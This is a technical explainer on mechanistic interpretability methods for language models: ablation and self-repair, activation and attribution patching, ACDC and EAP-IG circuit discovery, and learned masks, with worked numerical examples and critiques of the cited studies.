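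Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes LayerNorm scale up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, though no component has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but warn that the figure is rough. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank the stream on 100% of the tokens they examined, compared with 90.66% for resample ablation.

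Researchers disagree about whether the rest is repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair is opposition that was already present in the intact model and disappears along with what it opposed. In the name-completion circuit, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed law were of this opposing kind. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, give a reason to expect such opposition to be common. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when the previous layer writes more. Removing a layer therefore also removes the next layer's correction of it.

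Opposition can't be the full explanation. Patrawala and colleagues did not find their pattern in GPT-2. The contribution of head 10.6 also triples when the name movers are removed, so more is happening than an opposing head becoming inactive. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, the backup response grew and the suppression of copied tokens fell almost to zero.

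The same experiments show a limit of path patching. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads, the backup heads did not compensate. Whatever triggers them apparently reaches them by other routes, so patching connections one at a time could miss the relationship.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that "backup" may be a misleading name. On other text, the backup name movers move names even in ordinary runs, so several heads may be able to do the task, with later ones acting only if it hasn't been done yet. This would explain repair without assuming any training pressure towards robustness. The explanation fits name movers better than previous token and induction heads, whose loss does not seem to be repaired.

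### Why single scores don't add up

Vaidyanathan and colleagues extended their analysis of interaction from single components to sets. For two heads under noising:

loss from both = loss from A + loss from B + interaction between A and B

In the example above, this is 3 = 0 + 0 + 3. For three heads, the formula has an interaction term for each pair and one for all three together. Patching heads one at a time measures none of these interaction terms.

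Their measurements in GPT-2 small show interactions between heads large enough to reverse a conclusion. Noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised. Whether these heads help or hurt depends on the state of the rest of the model, so no single number can describe their importance.

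Interactions also show which heads compensate for which. Noising the three name movers raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and changed head 11.2 from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But it changed the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, by at most 0.02. These three look more like weaker name movers that are always active than like backups. This doesn't strictly contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because they measured each head's direct contribution to the logits, while these figures also include its effects through later components.

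These always-active heads are also easy to miss with noising. The four that resemble name movers rank between 15th and 128th of the 144 heads under noising, but between 4th and 12th under denoising. Serial connections have the opposite effect on summed scores. Each S-inhibition head relies on signals from the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. In all 36 pairings between these groups, noising one head made the other matter less, so adding their separate scores counts part of the same loss twice.

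Single-patch scores therefore do not always identify the best set of components. Suppose A and B carry the same information and either one restores 3 logits, while C carries something else and restores 2. A and B have the highest scores but together restore only 3 logits, while A and C together restore 5. Single scores still help to narrow the search, and Rushing and Nanda note that the most important heads usually stand out even after partial repair. But choosing between sets requires patching whole sets together, and the result can depend on which sets are tested. In the knockouts of the 26-head circuit, random sets and natural groups revealed no serious gap, but a deliberate search found one.

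## What does exhaustive patching cost, and how much do gradient estimates save?

Each patched run measures the effect of one replacement, so the number of runs in a full sweep depends on how finely the experimenter divides the model. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each token of a 15-token prompt takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs for one pair of prompts, and averaging over 500 pairs takes about 1.1 million runs.

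Neurons are far more numerous. GPT-2 small has 3,072 in each of its 12 MLPs, or 36,864 in total, and 552,960 if each is counted separately at every token of a 15-token prompt. The number of connections also grows quickly, because each component can feed every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 connections between heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts the neurons of a larger model, Chinchilla 70B, over a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

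| What each run patches | Model | Runs per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| A head, at all tokens together | GPT-2 small | 144 |
| A head at one of 15 tokens | GPT-2 small | 2,160 |
| A connection between components | GPT-2 small | 32,491 |
| A neuron at one of 15 tokens | GPT-2 small | 552,960 |
| A neuron at one of 1,024 tokens | Chinchilla 70B | 2.7 billion |

At 1,000 runs a second, which is optimistic for a model of that size, the last sweep would take a month for a single prompt pair.

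Small sweeps take little compute, though. Munigety found the three name movers and the negative head 10.7 in GPT-2 small in about seven minutes on a CPU, partly because the sweep patched heads only at the final token, which takes 144 runs per pair. Such a sweep can't find heads that act at the second "John", such as the duplicate token heads, so it doesn't recover the whole name-completion circuit, although Munigety says it does.

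### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, were more concerned with researchers' labour than with computing time. They call the amount of manual inspection in circuit research a major obstacle to studying larger models. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching. It treats the model as a graph in which heads and MLPs are nodes and the connections between them are edges, and it works as follows:

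1. Start with the full graph and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time, those from later layers first, and replace the signal on the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the reduced graph. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

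Once ACDC removes an edge, that edge keeps its corrupted value for the rest of the search. ACDC therefore tests later edges in a partly corrupted model, whereas an ordinary sweep tests each edge with the rest of the model intact.

The algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of runs grows with the number of edges, which is at most about the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) incorrectly describes this growth as exponential in the number of nodes. On name completion in GPT-2 small, one search took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It used 50 prompts from a single template and didn't separate each head's query, key and value, which leaves about 11,600 edges. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

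With τ = 0.0575, the eight-minute search kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but it missed the negative name movers. Lowering τ to about 0.004 recovered them in a graph of 443 edges, which also included heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Those extra heads could be errors or parts of the circuit that the manual search missed.

On the year-completion task, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them belong to the circuit that earlier researchers had described, and they cover all five of its component types. However, Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in that circuit, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. They also warn that hand-made circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones.

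The order of the tests affects the result because ACDC never reconsiders a removal. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other. Order also mattered in a real two-layer model, where testing each layer's heads in increasing order gave better circuits.

A related problem is that the threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With τ = 0.0575, ten removals that each raise the divergence by 0.05 all pass, and together they raise it by 0.5. An edge may therefore be tested on a nearly intact model or a degraded one, depending on how early it is tested.

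### A straight line in place of a run

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, because a separate run for each becomes impractical with large models or fine-grained patches. Kramár and colleagues trace the formula to earlier papers, from 2016 and 2017, on making image networks smaller and faster.

Let m(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, when one component in the base run has activation a and the later layers recompute. Activation patching measures m(a_source) − m(a_base). The gradient ∇m(a_base) lists how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation moves away from its base value. If those rates stayed constant all the way to the source value, the total change would be the distance multiplied by the rate:

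m(a_source) − m(a_base) ≈ (a_source − a_base) · ∇m(a_base)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it ignores curvature in m. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1, 2) in the base run and (3, 1) in the source run, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The difference is (2, −1), so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 logits.

One ordinary run on the source prompt gives a_source for every component, and one on the base prompt gives a_base. A single backward pass, the procedure used to calculate gradients in training, gives the gradient for every component. It starts at the metric and works back through the layers, calculating each activation's gradient from the gradients of the later activations it feeds. Each component's estimate then takes one dot product.

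In GPT-2 XL, patching each of 1,200 heads separately at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 runs. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four runs, and Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all tokens together and then patch only the important heads token by token. If 20 heads looked important, that would take 1,200 + 20 × 100 = 3,200 runs, and the speed-up would be 800 times.

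### Where the straight line fails

Gradient estimates are accurate for some changes in attention and inaccurate for others. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and s is the gap between their attention scores. The weight on the first token is w = 1 / (1 + e^−s). Suppose the logit difference rises linearly by 4 as w goes from 0 to 1, so its slope with respect to s is 4w(1 − w). The table compares the true effect of changing s with the gradient estimate.

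| Score gap s, base → source | Weight w, base → source | True change in logit difference | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → −0.2 | 0.55 → 0.45 | −0.399 | −0.396 |
| 8 → −8 | 0.9997 → 0.0003 | −4.00 | −0.02 |
| 0 → −8 | 0.50 → 0.0003 | −2.00 | −8.00 |

The gradient estimate is accurate to within 1% when the gap moves from 0.2 to −0.2, because the curve is nearly straight there. At a gap of 8, the head is saturated, meaning it already attends almost entirely to one token. The curve is nearly flat there, so the estimate misses more than 99% of the effect. Starting from a gap of 0, where the curve is steepest, the estimate is four times the true effect.

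LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream, can make gradient estimates inaccurate for large patches. For example, if LayerNorm scales a two-dimensional stream to length 1 and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), the correct result is (0, 1). The gradient estimate is (1, 1), which adds the new direction without removing the old one. Nanda suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant, which gives the right answer here. Kramár and colleagues calculate that this helps when the original and patched streams have similar lengths but point in very different directions, and mostly makes the estimate worse when they are close together.

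Nanda's experiments on name completion in GPT-2 small fit this pattern. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers. They were poor for the residual stream and for the first MLP, which in this model works largely as an extension of the token embeddings. Nanda also noticed that an error in the estimates can be useful, because attribution patching may flag a backup head that activation patching would miss. The responses of backup heads can cancel out over a full patch but still give a steep slope at the starting point.

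Gradient estimates that agree with activation patching in one model may not agree with it in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the residual stream in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The estimates closely tracked activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. The success is more surprising than the failure, because Nanda expected the approximation to be bad in the residual stream. Wulff and Cangelosi ran real patches on the layers the estimates picked out, which is a sensible precaution in any new model.

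### Two repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues studied the errors that gradient estimates make on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They were mainly concerned with false negatives, which are important components that receive low scores. These are harder to catch than false positives, because finding them requires actually patching all the remaining components rather than just the highest-scoring ones. The researchers found two common causes of false negatives, saturation and cancellation, and their improved method, AtP\*, has a remedy for each.

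AtP\* handles saturation by computing the attention weights exactly. To score a query, it combines the source query with the base keys, calculates the new weights, and multiplies the change in weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights. It treats keys in a similar way. In the example with a gap of 8, the weight falls by 0.9993 and the metric changes by 4 per unit of weight, so the corrected estimate is −4.00. Applying this to every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

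Cancellation happens when a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers nearly offset each other. If a component adds 3 to the metric directly and subtracts 2.7 through a later layer, its true effect is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the later layer's contribution by 10%, making it 2.97, the estimate falls to 0.03, a tenth of the true effect.

GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers, and the estimate is 3 with the responding layer blocked, 0 with the component's own layer blocked, and 0.03 with any of the other ten blocked. GradDrop divides the sum by 11, one less than the number of layers, which gives 3.3 / 11 = 0.3. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but the component no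 longer looks irrelevant.

GradDrop takes more computation than the attention correction because it needs extra backward passes. The evidence that it works by undoing cancellation is mixed. Kramár and colleagues measured the ratio of direct effect to total effect for the three neurons whose scores improved most, and found 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The two high ratios fit the explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect for its indirect effects to cancel, although effects along different indirect routes might still cancel each other. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the need for GradDrop. For averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend the attention correction alone for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

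AtP\* only ranks the components, and the experimenter then patches the top ones to measure their actual effects. Kramár and colleagues also propose checking the rest by patching random subsets of them and comparing, for each component, the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on how large a missed effect could be, provided that effects roughly add up, which self-repair can prevent.

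Most tests in the AtP\* paper used noising. AtP\* performed notably worse with denoising on name completion, which the paper could not satisfactorily explain. Nanda's original version of attribution patching estimates denoising effects, so the good results for noising may not carry over to it.

### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to the connections in a circuit. For an edge from component u to component v:

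score(u → v) = (u_source − u_base) · ∇m(input of v)

The input to v is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. A small change on any incoming edge therefore has the same effect as an equal change in the sum, so one gradient is enough for all the edges into v. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the token embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receivers (a query, key and value input for each head, an input for each MLP, and the logits). Each of the 32,491 edge scores is the dot product of the difference in one sender's output and the gradient at one receiver's input.

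Syed and colleagues compared these scores with real patches in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the true effects. The largest errors came from edges that start at the token embeddings. Syed and colleagues suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, which makes the metric curve sharply between the two prompts. The ranking was still good enough to discard most of the irrelevant edges, and they recommend running ACDC on the rest.

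The method also can't use KL divergence, the measure ACDC normally relies on, to compare the patched model's predictions with the original's. The method takes gradients before any patch is applied, when the two sets of predictions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Every gradient is zero at that point, so every edge would score zero.

Hanna and colleagues deal with both flat gradients and KL divergence by measuring the gradient at several points. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), blends the embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. They use five blends, so in theory the method takes about five times as long as measuring the gradient once.

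The saturated head shows why this helps. Assume blending the prompts moves the score gap s evenly from −8 to 8. Five steps then put it at −4.8, −1.6, 1.6, 4.8 and 8. The average of w(1 − w) over these points is 0.059, compared with 0.0003 at the base value. Multiplying this average by 4 and by the distance of −16 gives −3.79, close to the true −4.00.

In a real model, adding more steps doesn't make the score converge on the result of patching one edge, because a blended prompt changes every activation in the model, not just the signal on that edge. Syed and colleagues also suspected that abnormal inputs like these blends caused their largest errors. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than those from plain edge attribution patching on many tasks, but that circuits chosen from real patching scores were sometimes more faithful than either.

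*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), on editing a model's knowledge, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), on models that overstate their confidence, both chose EAP-IG as a compromise between accuracy and compute. Both define the plain edge score as the activation times its gradient, without subtracting a source activation, so it estimates the effect of zero ablation instead of the effect of swapping activations between prompts.

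Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to score each component or edge. Choosing a circuit from those scores is a separate step, although the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the passes as finding the circuit itself. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy search through the scored edges gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges.

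### What a better estimate would not fix

Even a perfect estimate of single-patch effects would miss interactions, as the patches themselves do. In Conmy's toy OR gate, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the outputs of the two heads and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When both heads output 1, the gradient with respect to each is zero. Conmy and colleagues tried a score that equals attribution patching apart from its sign, and did not identify either head with it. The zero estimate is correct for single patches, because noising either head alone leaves the output at 1.

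When both heads output 0, the gradient with respect to each head is 1, so the two estimated effects add up to 2, but restoring both heads raises the output by only 1. A linear estimate for a set of components is always the sum of their separate estimates, so it can't represent redundancy or cooperation between them.

Gradient estimates also leave the experimenter to choose the replacement activation, which could be zero, an average or the value from another prompt. In plain attribution patching, trying a different replacement takes little extra compute, because the gradient in the base run stays the same and only the difference between the source and base activations changes. But the gradient provides no basis for choosing one replacement over another.

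## How does a learned mask select a set of components?

Single patches and gradient estimates score each component separately, so they miss interactions between components. A learned mask selects the whole set together, with gradient descent adjusting the mask until the patched model behaves in a specified way. The technique came from work on making networks smaller and is older than causal tracing.

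### Masks before causal tracing

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested how many attention heads a translation model needs. Their model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, had 48 heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then trained the gates to preserve translation quality while closing as many as possible. On one English–Russian dataset, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model. The last heads to be closed tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

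Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder rather than intervening on a finished model. They trained its weights along with the gates, so the remaining heads could learn the functions of the removed ones. Their result shows that an encoder can work with ten heads, but not that the original encoder relied on those ten.

DiffMask (differentiable masking) does not change the model's weights. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) developed it in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* to improve on erasure, which explains a prediction by deleting as many input words as possible without changing that prediction. They objected that searching for the words to delete is slow, and that erasure suffers from "hindsight bias" because a word can be deleted without changing the prediction even if the model used it.

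The DiffMask paper uses the example of a small network that decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. Erasure deletes everything except a single 8, because the network still answers "more 8s" when given only that digit. But the network must have counted both digits to be right on nearly every list. DiffMask instead trains a small classifier to read the network's hidden layers and predict which inputs can be removed, so each deletion must be based on something the network has already computed. On this task it kept all the 8s and 1s and discarded the other digits. A variant masks hidden states instead of input words, which makes it an intervention on activations.

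De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, name two shortcomings of earlier work by Lakretz's and Vig's groups. Those methods can detect only single neurons, because testing combinations takes too much computation, and setting a neuron to zero may not switch off its function. The paper describes both groups as zeroing neurons one by one. That is true of Lakretz's first study, but Vig and colleagues swapped in values from another sentence and built up sets of heads greedily. A greedy search can still miss components that matter only together.

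There are certainly too many combinations to test. De Cao and colleagues estimated that a full search of sets of up to four units in an LSTM with 1,300 units would take more than 10^12 evaluations. That figure is too high unless it counts each ordering of the same four units separately. There are about 1.2 × 10^11 distinct sets, which would take nearly four years to test at 1,000 evaluations a second. There are about 3.1 × 10^13 sets of five, which would take nearly a thousand years. Each evaluation would also have to find the best replacement values for the units in the set.

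All three papers appeared before Meng and colleagues published causal tracing in 2022, so none of them was a response to it.

### Why a yes-or-no choice is hard to train

Most of these methods use the same mixing formula. For a component with mask value z:

activation used = (1 − z) × original value + z × replacement

Setting z = 0 leaves the component unchanged, and setting z = 1 replaces it completely. The replacement can be a vector learned along with the mask, as in De Cao's work, or a value copied from another run, as in activation patching. A sparsity penalty keeps the set small by increasing the training loss for each component with a non-zero z.

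Gradient descent cannot directly train a strict yes-or-no mask, because it relies on how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. Suppose z is 1 whenever an underlying weight is above 0. Moving that weight from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves z at 1, so the model's output and the number of patched components do not change. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where z jumps and no gradient exists.

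REINFORCE can learn a mask without needing a gradient through it. It tries random masks and makes the choices in successful ones more likely. It learns slowly because every component in a mask gets credit for the result, whether or not it contributed.

Researchers can also let z take any value between 0 and 1 during training and round it afterwards. How well this works depends on the penalty. Suppose heads A and B each raise the logit difference by 3 when fully patched, their effects add, and the goal is a rise of 3.

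| z for A | z for B | Rise in logit difference | Components patched (L0) | Sum of z (L1) | Sum of √z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Researchers want to keep the number of patched components, called the L0 norm, low, but it has no useful gradient. The sum of the mask values does, but it penalizes half-patching both heads the same as fully patching one. Rounding the mask values in the second row could then patch both heads or neither, for a rise of 6 or 0. Summing the square roots of the mask values instead penalizes the split more and favours values near 0 or 1.

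Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, found a way to penalise the number of open gates almost directly. They were pruning weights to make networks faster, and Voita's group and both De Cao papers adopted their method. Each gate is random, and training adjusts a number a that makes it more or less likely to open:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and compute s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + a) / β). The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, for example 0.5, controls how strongly s clusters near the two ends.
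2. Stretch the result slightly beyond that range: s′ = 1.2s − 0.1.
3. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1. The result is z.

With a = 0 and β = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives z = 0, a draw of 0.3 gives 0.09, and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. About 23% of draws give exactly 0 and another 23% give exactly 1. The distribution of z is called the Hard Concrete distribution. The exact zeros matter because even a tiny non-zero value lets some information through.

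The gate is nonzero with probability sigmoid(a + 1.2), which is 0.77 when a is 0 and 0.14 when a is −3. This probability changes smoothly with a, so the expected number of nonzero gates has a gradient even though the number in any single draw does not.

A straight-through estimator uses a binary mask when it runs the model, but calculates gradients as if the mask were continuous. Louizos and colleagues avoided it because its gradients are biased.

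### What the gradient of a mask measures

If the replacement comes from a source run, a small increase in z moves the activation slightly from its base value towards its source value. When nothing is patched yet, the gradient with respect to z is therefore the component's attribution patching score. Attribution patching computes this score once, with nothing patched, while mask training recomputes the gradient after every adjustment to the other components. If components A and B supply the same information, B's gradient shrinks as training patches A, and the penalty can then remove B.

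Intermediate mask values also help find components that only have an effect together. Suppose patching A and B has an effect of 3 × z_A × z_B, where z_A and z_B are their mask values. With both at 0, each gradient is zero, and patching either component alone also gives a score of zero. If both start at 0.5 instead, each gradient is 1.5, so training can raise them together. A Hard Concrete mask helps in a similar way, because B is sometimes open by chance when training tests A.

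Mask training can still inherit other errors from gradients, such as overlooking a saturated attention head.

### Five units in an LSTM

De Cao and colleagues tested their method on the LSTM that Lakretz had studied. In one task, they tried to make the model choose the wrong verb form, a plural verb after a singular subject or the reverse. In the other, they tried to switch the predicted pronoun between "he" and "she" for sentences from Vig's occupation dataset, such as "The [occupation] [verb] because".

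They trained the mask and the replacement values together to minimise the probability of the word the model preferred divided by the probability of the alternative. A ratio below 1 meant that the prediction had flipped. An additional penalty discouraged changes to the model's predictions elsewhere in the sentence. Replacing the units only at the subject gave these averages:

| Task | Units replaced, out of 1,300 | Predictions flipped |
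|---|---|---|
| Verb number | 5.0 | 88.8% |
| Pronoun | 5.7 | 95.8% |

Replacing the units at every word before the prediction worked even better, flipping 99.3% of verbs and all of the pronouns with an average of 3.3 units.

The method was also much faster than REINFORCE and found smaller sets of units. On average over 25 runs, it took half an hour to find 4.3 units that flipped 92.3% of predictions. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find six units that flipped 87.6%, or 5.2 hours to find 20 units that flipped all of them. De Cao and colleagues write that REINFORCE was always less accurate, but in their own results it was more accurate with 20 units.

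When activations were replaced at every word, the mask selected Lakretz's unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also selected units 79 and 498 in every run, which Lakretz and colleagues had not found by zeroing units one at a time. This supports searching for sets of units. But when De Cao and colleagues intervened only at the subject, the mask selected neither 776 nor 988. They suggest that the units selected there set up a memory of the subject's number, which other units then hold. If so, neither list includes all the units involved.

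The fitted replacement values also limit what the result means. An LSTM unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, and many of the fitted values were at or very near those limits, which ordinary sentences may rarely reach. Flipping a prediction this way shows that the units can control it, but not that they normally do. Lakretz's zeroing experiments provide separate evidence for units 776 and 988, but not for most of the others.

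De Cao and colleagues conclude that the selected units have no other discernible role, partly because the penalty on side effects seemed to make little difference. That is true of most of their results, but for verb number with replacement at every word, leaving out the penalty raised the average change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, from 0.075 to 0.208. In that case the units did affect other predictions, and training had to find replacement values that limited those effects.

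### Specifying what a patch should do

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) trained a mask on activation patching, copying the replacement activations from another run. They studied how LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model from Meta, does arithmetic with variables. They suspected that some components copy the value of a variable x to the final token, where later components use it to calculate the answer.

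Their method describes the wanted components by what should happen when someone patches them. Each training example has an original prompt, an alternate prompt that supplies the activations, and a target answer. They used two kinds of example, shown here with made-up numbers:

| Requirement | Original prompt | Alternate prompt | Target after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the value of x | x = 52, y = 31, x + y | x = 22, y = 31, x + y | 53, the alternate answer |
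| Ignore the operation | x = 52, y = 31, x + y | x = 52, y = 31, x − y | 83, the original answer |

Components that carry only the value of x should satisfy both requirements, because copying their activations from the alternate prompt changes the answer when x differs but not when only the operation differs.

The mask covered 1,640 components (1,600 attention heads and 40 MLPs), all patched at the final token. Earlier patches affect the inputs of later components, so each component's own value already reflects them when the program mixes in the alternate value. The loss was based on the logit difference between the original and alternate answers. Training alternated between the value requirement, which pushed this difference towards the alternate answer, and the operation requirement, which pushed it towards the original. Davies and colleagues used 90 examples and a square-root penalty,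 then rounded every mask value to 0 or 1. This left ten components, one of about 4 × 10^25 possible sets of that size.

They tested the result on new problems, counting an answer as right if its first digit was right. Training on the value requirement alone also gave a mask of ten components, but a very different one:

| Mask trained on | Follows the value of x | Ignores the operation | Components selected |
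|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no patch) | 18% | 91% | None |
| Value requirement | 93% | 11% | Ten MLPs, mostly in late layers |
| Both requirements | 84% | 82% | Nine heads in the middle layers and one MLP |

The mask trained on one requirement meets that requirement better, probably because late MLPs write the finished answer, which Davies and colleagues offer as a possible explanation. Copying these MLPs' outputs moves the whole answer from one prompt to the other, and that answer depends on the operation as well as on x. A researcher who looked only at the 93% could easily conclude that these MLPs retrieve the variable.

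The mask trained on both requirements also worked on multiplication, which was not in the training data. The patched model's answers followed the value of x on 84% of problems and were unaffected by a switch between addition and multiplication on 91%, close to the unpatched model's 93%. This is good evidence that the ten components carry the value of x in a form several operations can use. It doesn't show that the model needs all ten, or that no other components carry the same value. When Davies and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, masks with fewer than about ten components failed to transfer the value reliably, so ten is roughly the smallest number their training could find.

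Other kinds of mask also benefit from requirements about what should not change. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained gates that scale down attention heads instead of patching them. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct small word tasks, such as producing antonyms, using either a written instruction or ten examples. The gates had to make the model fail with one format and succeed with the other. On a task left out of training, accuracy with the unwanted format fell to about zero, while accuracy with the other usually did not fall much. In one exception, gates that suppressed learning from examples on the singular–plural task also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. The two formats therefore use partly separate heads, but how separate they are depends on the task.

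### When one head is too weak

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used masks because single patches had too little effect. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a list such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers, which they called filter heads, attended from the final token to the item that fitted the question. They suspected that these heads' query vectors, which determine what a head attends to, encode the condition "is a fruit".

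To test this, they copied the queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt with a different list and a different question, such as one asking for a vehicle. If the queries carry the condition, the model should now pick the fruit from the new list. But patching one head was often not enough to change the answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the other filter heads, which were still selecting for vehicles, and to the backup mechanisms that other researchers had found in name completion.

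They therefore trained a mask over all the heads to raise the logit of the new target and lower those of the other items, with a penalty on the sum of the mask values. It selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total. Patching the queries of all 79 at once made the model choose the intended item in 86.3% of tests, while patching 79 random heads never did. The learned set also worked better than 79 heads chosen by their single-patch scores or by their attention patterns. This comparison is the most direct evidence that training a mask improved on ranking the heads, because all three sets were the same size.

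Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the selected heads. When they stopped the 79 heads from bringing information from the list to the final token, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. Disabling the selected heads had much less effect on two other tasks. Accuracy was 89.8% without the 64 heads selected for counting the items of a given type, and 98.6% without the 21 selected for checking whether such an item was present. Training a mask produces a set of heads whether or not the model depends on them, so researchers need a separate test like this one to find out whether it does.

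The heads also depend on the form of the prompt. They transferred well from objects to people's professions (83.6%), less well to nationalities (50.4%), and hardly at all to rhymes (4.1%). When the question came before the list, patching them had almost no effect. Further patching experiments suggested that, with this order, the model marks each item as a match or not while reading it, so little filtering remains to be done at the final token.

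The training formula, as published, mixes each head's source query with the query stored from the unpatched run, which may matter for redundancy. During training, unselected heads therefore can't adjust their queries in response to the patch. In the tests they can, because only the selected heads have fixed queries. The high success rate shows that the selected heads usually overcome any such response, but the mask was not directly trained to do so.

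### Masks of exactly 32 heads

A penalty controls the size of a set only indirectly, and researchers have to tune its strength. Sharma and colleagues found that too weak a penalty kept heads that didn't help on other prompts, while too strong a penalty removed heads that did. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set the size directly instead. They ranked the heads by a learned score, patched exactly the top k in each run, and trained the scores with a straight-through estimator.

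Zou and colleagues studied whether models can report changes to their own activations. Their prompt lists ten words, and the experimenter either adds a vector representing some concept to the activations at one of them or changes nothing. The text is the same either way, and the model has to name the affected position or answer "none". The researchers looked for gate heads, their term for heads that influence whether the model reports any position at all.

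They trained two masks for each of three models. The gate-on mask copies head outputs from a run with an added vector into an unaltered run, to make the model report a position. The gate-off mask does the reverse, to make the model answer "none". Both masks patch heads only at the final token and in selected middle layers. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the positions, though training used only one. The last two columns compare the number of heads the two masks share with the number expected if both sets of heads were drawn at random from the same layers. The paper does not include this calculation.

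| Model | Reports a position, before → after gate-on patch | Answers "none", before → after gate-off patch | Heads shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% → 41.8% | 37.7% → 81.5% | 18 of 32 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.2% → 69.3% | 25.3% → 60.7% | 16 of 32 | 8 |
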